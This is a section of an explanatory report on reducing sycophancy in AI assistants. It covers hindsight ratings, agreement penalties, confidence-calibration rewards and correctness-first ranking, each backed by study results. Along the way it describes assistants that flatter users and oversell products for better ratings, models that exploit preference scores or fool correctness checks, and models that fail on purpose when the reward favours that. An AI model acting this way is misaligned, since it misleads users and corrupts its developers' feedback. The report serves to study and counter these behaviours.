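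In companies, the person who accepts an assistant's work often isn't the last to check it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI programming tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes. This extra checking limited how much additional software the firms produced.

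This could mean that programmers checked their own work less and left more errors for their colleagues to find. It could also mean that AI agents wrote code that was harder to review, however carefully the programmer had read it first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how much checking programmers did before they submitted the code.

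## How can approval be made to follow correctness?

Approval follows correctness more closely when people give it after seeing the consequences, and it does less harm when it counts only towards answers that pass a separate check. In one experiment, training a shopping assistant on ratings given after simulated purchases, rather than immediate ratings, cut customers' regret rate from 64% to 23%. Most other remedies have been tried only on small models, and nearly all of them need a way to recognise right answers.

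OpenAI's newer launch checks can stop a flattering model from reaching the public. The remedies below act earlier, on the feedback and how training uses it, or later, when someone is using the finished assistant.

### Rating after the outcome

A customer who rates a shopping assistant straight after the conversation is partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out. They don't yet know whether the television has the resolution they asked for, and their expectations depend on what the assistant told them. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making customers too optimistic. *RLHS*, the project behind the shop models described earlier, tested a way to remove this incentive.

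A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything. A second model, called the world model, then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the customer wanted. The evaluator sees this outcome before choosing the better of two conversations. As long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, overselling a product can't improve its simulated outcome.

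In training, Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the world model. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. The outcome was scored as −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

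| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to choose the better one. Hindsight training also seems to have made immediate ratings more informative. They correlated with the value of the purchase for the assistant trained in hindsight (p = 0.0005), but there was no detectable correlation for the other (p = 0.47).

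The benefit carried over slightly to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50, and the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43.

This method suits a shop because a product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution. For the heat-pump report, the world model would have to predict how the manager's presentation would go, and if its prediction relied on the same wrong growth figure, the presentation would appear to go well. Hindsight can also miss errors of omission. People in the experiment received no further information if they didn't buy anything, so a customer wrongly told that no product was suitable would never find out.

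A company could wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. Cursor does this when it checks whether code is still there an hour later. Waiting avoids the world model's mistakes, but it is slow for advice whose results take months to appear, and some errors are never discovered.

### Giving raters a way to check

A reference, a tool or a list of possible faults can also help raters judge answers better at the time. In the medical experiment, people accepted 95% of accurate answers and 87% of less accurate ones. If a reference had shown them whether half of the answers of each kind were accurate, and they had judged the rest as before, they would have accepted 97.5% of the accurate answers and 43.5% of the less accurate ones. This would have raised J from 0.08 to 0.54.

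That is a best case, because it assumes that the reference is right and that people use it. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run their own tests and still misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs. Using tools also takes time, which paid raters may not have.

Another option is to ask raters separately whether an answer was pleasant and whether it was right. Developers could then see where the two ratings differ and decide how much weight to give each. But raters still need the knowledge to judge accuracy. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers and the medical participants judged accuracy separately, and both groups still missed many errors.

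The same separation is possible when models are the judges. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) uses one reward model to score correctness and another to score preference. The preference model compares each new answer with one that has a perfect correctness score, so a pleasing answer earns the preference reward only if it is preferred to a correct one.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

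Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the ratings. By their amplification theorem, training makes agreement with a false belief more common when agreeing answers have a larger average weight, e^(β × reward), than correcting ones. Their penalty cancels exactly that difference:

penalty = max(0, ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers) / β).

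Training subtracts the penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief. In the earlier example with β = 1, agreeing answers had an average weight of about 15.7 and correcting answers about 2.7, so the penalty is ln(15.7 / 2.7), or about 1.76 points. Both kinds of answer then have an average weight of about 2.7, so agreement stays as common as before training. If correcting answers already have the larger weight, the penalty is zero.

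Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that don't become more sycophantic during RLHF, the one trained with a penalty on agreeing answers is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones, both among answers that agree and among those that don't.

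However, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. A model that gave in to 40% of false beliefs before this training would still give in to 40% afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for each question is impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all questions with false beliefs. That version holds sycophancy steady on average, so it could still rise on some questions if it fell on others.

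Detecting answers that endorse the user's view is the harder problem, because an answer can do so subtly, through which facts it includes. A model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. And because the penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, someone has to know which beliefs are false. Penalising all agreement would avoid that problem, but it would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

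Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score how sycophantic an answer was based on a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A language model wrote up to 32 reviews of each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the review with the highest reward.

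The researchers measured how much more often a review became kinder when the user said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. As the researchers chose from more reviews, this gap grew with the ordinary reward but shrank with the penalty. They didn't train a model on the new reward, and they left possible harm to its other abilities for later work. The penalty reduced flattery in this test, but the test didn't show that it improved accuracy, because poems have no answer key.

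Training on examples can also fail to generalise. Papadatos and Freedman describe a study by Wei and colleagues, who trained four models on survey questions where the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on such questions, but the improvement didn't extend to politics or philosophy.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tries to train models without correct answers. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how common the different answers will be. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. In the main comparison, it worked as well as training on correct answers. But the paper attributes the improvement to the reward being higher for rarer answers, which aren't necessarily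 true.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being realistic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence loses 0.9², or 0.81, while one given at 50% loses only 0.25. The last column below shows the average reward for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

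| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, stating it earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

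Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
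| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, told to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other sets, the error was still 0.21, so a user couldn't fully rely on the stated confidence. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Its responses averaged 249 tokens, against 92, because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09, still far lower than with ordinary training.

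The two parts of the reward must be balanced carefully, because a model can earn the confidence reward by giving useless answers with no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that accuracy fell to almost zero when the Brier score was the only reward. Doubling the Brier score's weight is also risky, because a model with less than a 50% chance of being right then earns more reward by failing on purpose. On the hardest questions in one set, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness only, 20.3% with the ordinary Brier weight added and 9.6% with that weight doubled.

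This method can't make user approval informative, because c has to come from an answer key. If a developer used a thumbs-up instead, the model would score highest by outputting the chance that its answer would be approved, rather than the chance that it was right. If its users were like the medical participants, it would learn to output 89% confidence for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

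### Putting correctness first

Developers who can check some answers still have to decide how to combine the checks with approval. They usually use a weighted sum, which can score a well-liked wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a dull but right answer scores 0.3 for preference and a charming but wrong one scores 0.9. If correctness has 20% of the weight, the right answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 and the wrong one gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If correctness has 80%, the right answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.18.

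Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) avoid the weights in *G3PO* by ranking a model's answers to each question. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and preference decides only the order within each group. The method then converts the ranks into evenly spaced training signals from 2 down to −2. They compared it with other rewards on seven mathematics tests, using a model with 7 billion parameters.

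| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Preference only | 36.4% |
| Weighted sum, 20% correctness | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, 50% correctness | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, 80% correctness | 39.5% |
| Correctness first, then preference | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues credit the last 2.6 points to the strict priority for correctness. But if preference scores run from 0 to 1, the 80% weighting already puts every right answer above every wrong one. Those points may therefore come from the even spacing of the ranks, or from chance, since the mathematics results come from single training runs.

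They also trained for three times as long to see whether the model would exploit the preference score, and it did under both methods. With an equal sum of the two rewards, the average preference score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With ranking, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Answers became roughly twice as long in both cases.

When a question is so hard that every answer in a group is wrong, ranking orders the answers by preference alone, so training strengthens the most appealing wrong answer. Multiplying the two rewards avoids this because every wrong answer earns zero. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) does this for models that answer from documents, so that an answer can't earn a reward for faithfully repeating a document's mistake.

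Multiplying rewards instead of adding them matters most when one of them is easy to cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness check with a judge model that scored whether an answer resembled human work. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying the two rewards gave similar results. On a number puzzle, the model being trained could easily fool the correctness check, but the judge could easily spot the cheating. Adding the rewards still gave those answers some reward, while multiplying gave them none.

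Each of these methods depends on the check. If it marks a right answer wrong, ranking puts that answer below every answer marked right, however good it is. Many requests also have no automatic check. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses rules where they can verify an answer and a reward model for everything else. The heat-pump report would go to the reward model unless someone extracted its figures and checked each one.

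A simpler way to include user reactions is to count them only when an answer passes a threshold. Han and colleagues' untested suggestion to count hearts only on helpful answers is one example. Suppose a fact-checker passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and users approve of answers at the medical rates whether or not the answers pass. Counting approval only for answers that pass would reward about 86% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones.

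That gives a J of 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 of the checker alone. Approval adds nothing to accuracy here, but it can still help a developer choose the clearer or kinder of two answers that have passed. A helpfulness score would be a weaker check than this one because it comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

Filtering the approval data may not be enough. Han and colleagues found that their heart model gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal. Removing such cases from its training data helped only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

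### What users can do

The best-supported advice is to tell the assistant exactly what is wrong. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated feedback that identified the first serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. It compared giving this feedback in ordinary chat with correcting the mistake directly in the model's answer, deleting whatever depended on it and letting the model continue from there. The table shows the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B had solved.

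| | First answer | After nine rounds of chat feedback | After nine rounds of direct edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 55.0% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

Direct edits probably worked better because the model could no longer see its own error. When the researchers sent the same corrected text as a new message, with the old conversation still visible, the model solved 61.1% of the science questions. This suggests that someone whose chat product doesn't allow such edits could correct the draft, paste it into a new chat and ask the assistant to continue, though Choi and colleagues didn't test that exact procedure.

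The feedback came from GPT-5 mini, which had the right answers, so these gains are larger than most users should expect. The scores are also cumulative, so part of the rise may come from having more attempts. In a separate study, experts revising AI-written summaries were more satisfied with the result and less tired when they could edit the text directly. They rated a mixture of direct edits and chat highest.

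Someone who can't identify the error can still paste in a reliable source. In Tran's trivia experiment, pasting in a reliable one that contained the answer corrected most of the stubborn errors.

Some evidence also supports asking for a review without giving an opinion. Users' opinions swayed the default assistant in Naveed and Fain's study, and open questions gave the sycophantic chatbot in Bo and colleagues' study less to agree with. But neither result shows that a neutral request helps an assistant find more factual errors.

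Telling the assistant that something must be wrong also biases it and can make it abandon right answers, as Tran found. A more sensible request would be "Which figures in this report are least certain, and what source would settle each one?" This advice is plausible but untested. The question gives the manager something to look up and doesn't push the assistant to change a correct figure.

Instructions to put accuracy first can make an assistant stick to its answer, as they did for Naveed and Fain's objective version, but they don't give it more knowledge. Instructions also do little to make an assistant's confidence match its accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

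*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that assistants, on their own initiative, point out hidden assumptions and encourage people to reconsider when they keep asking for validation. This is a design idea, and the paper gives no evidence that it improves decisions.

### What people dislike about stricter assistants

An assistant that improves accuracy helps only if people are willing to use it. People rated Naveed and Fain's objective version lower, but that version was blunt as well as firm. Complaints that GPT-5 was too formal also suggest that tone is a large part of the problem.

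The shopping experiment suggests that people don't mind accuracy itself. The assistant trained in hindsight was more willing to admit that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, and people rated it almost as highly at the time as the one that misled them. But bad news about a television is easier to take than criticism of one's own opinion or work. The most promising design for giving such criticism may be an assistant that keeps its position while speaking warmly. Neither Naveed and Fain nor Ibrahim and colleagues tested this design.
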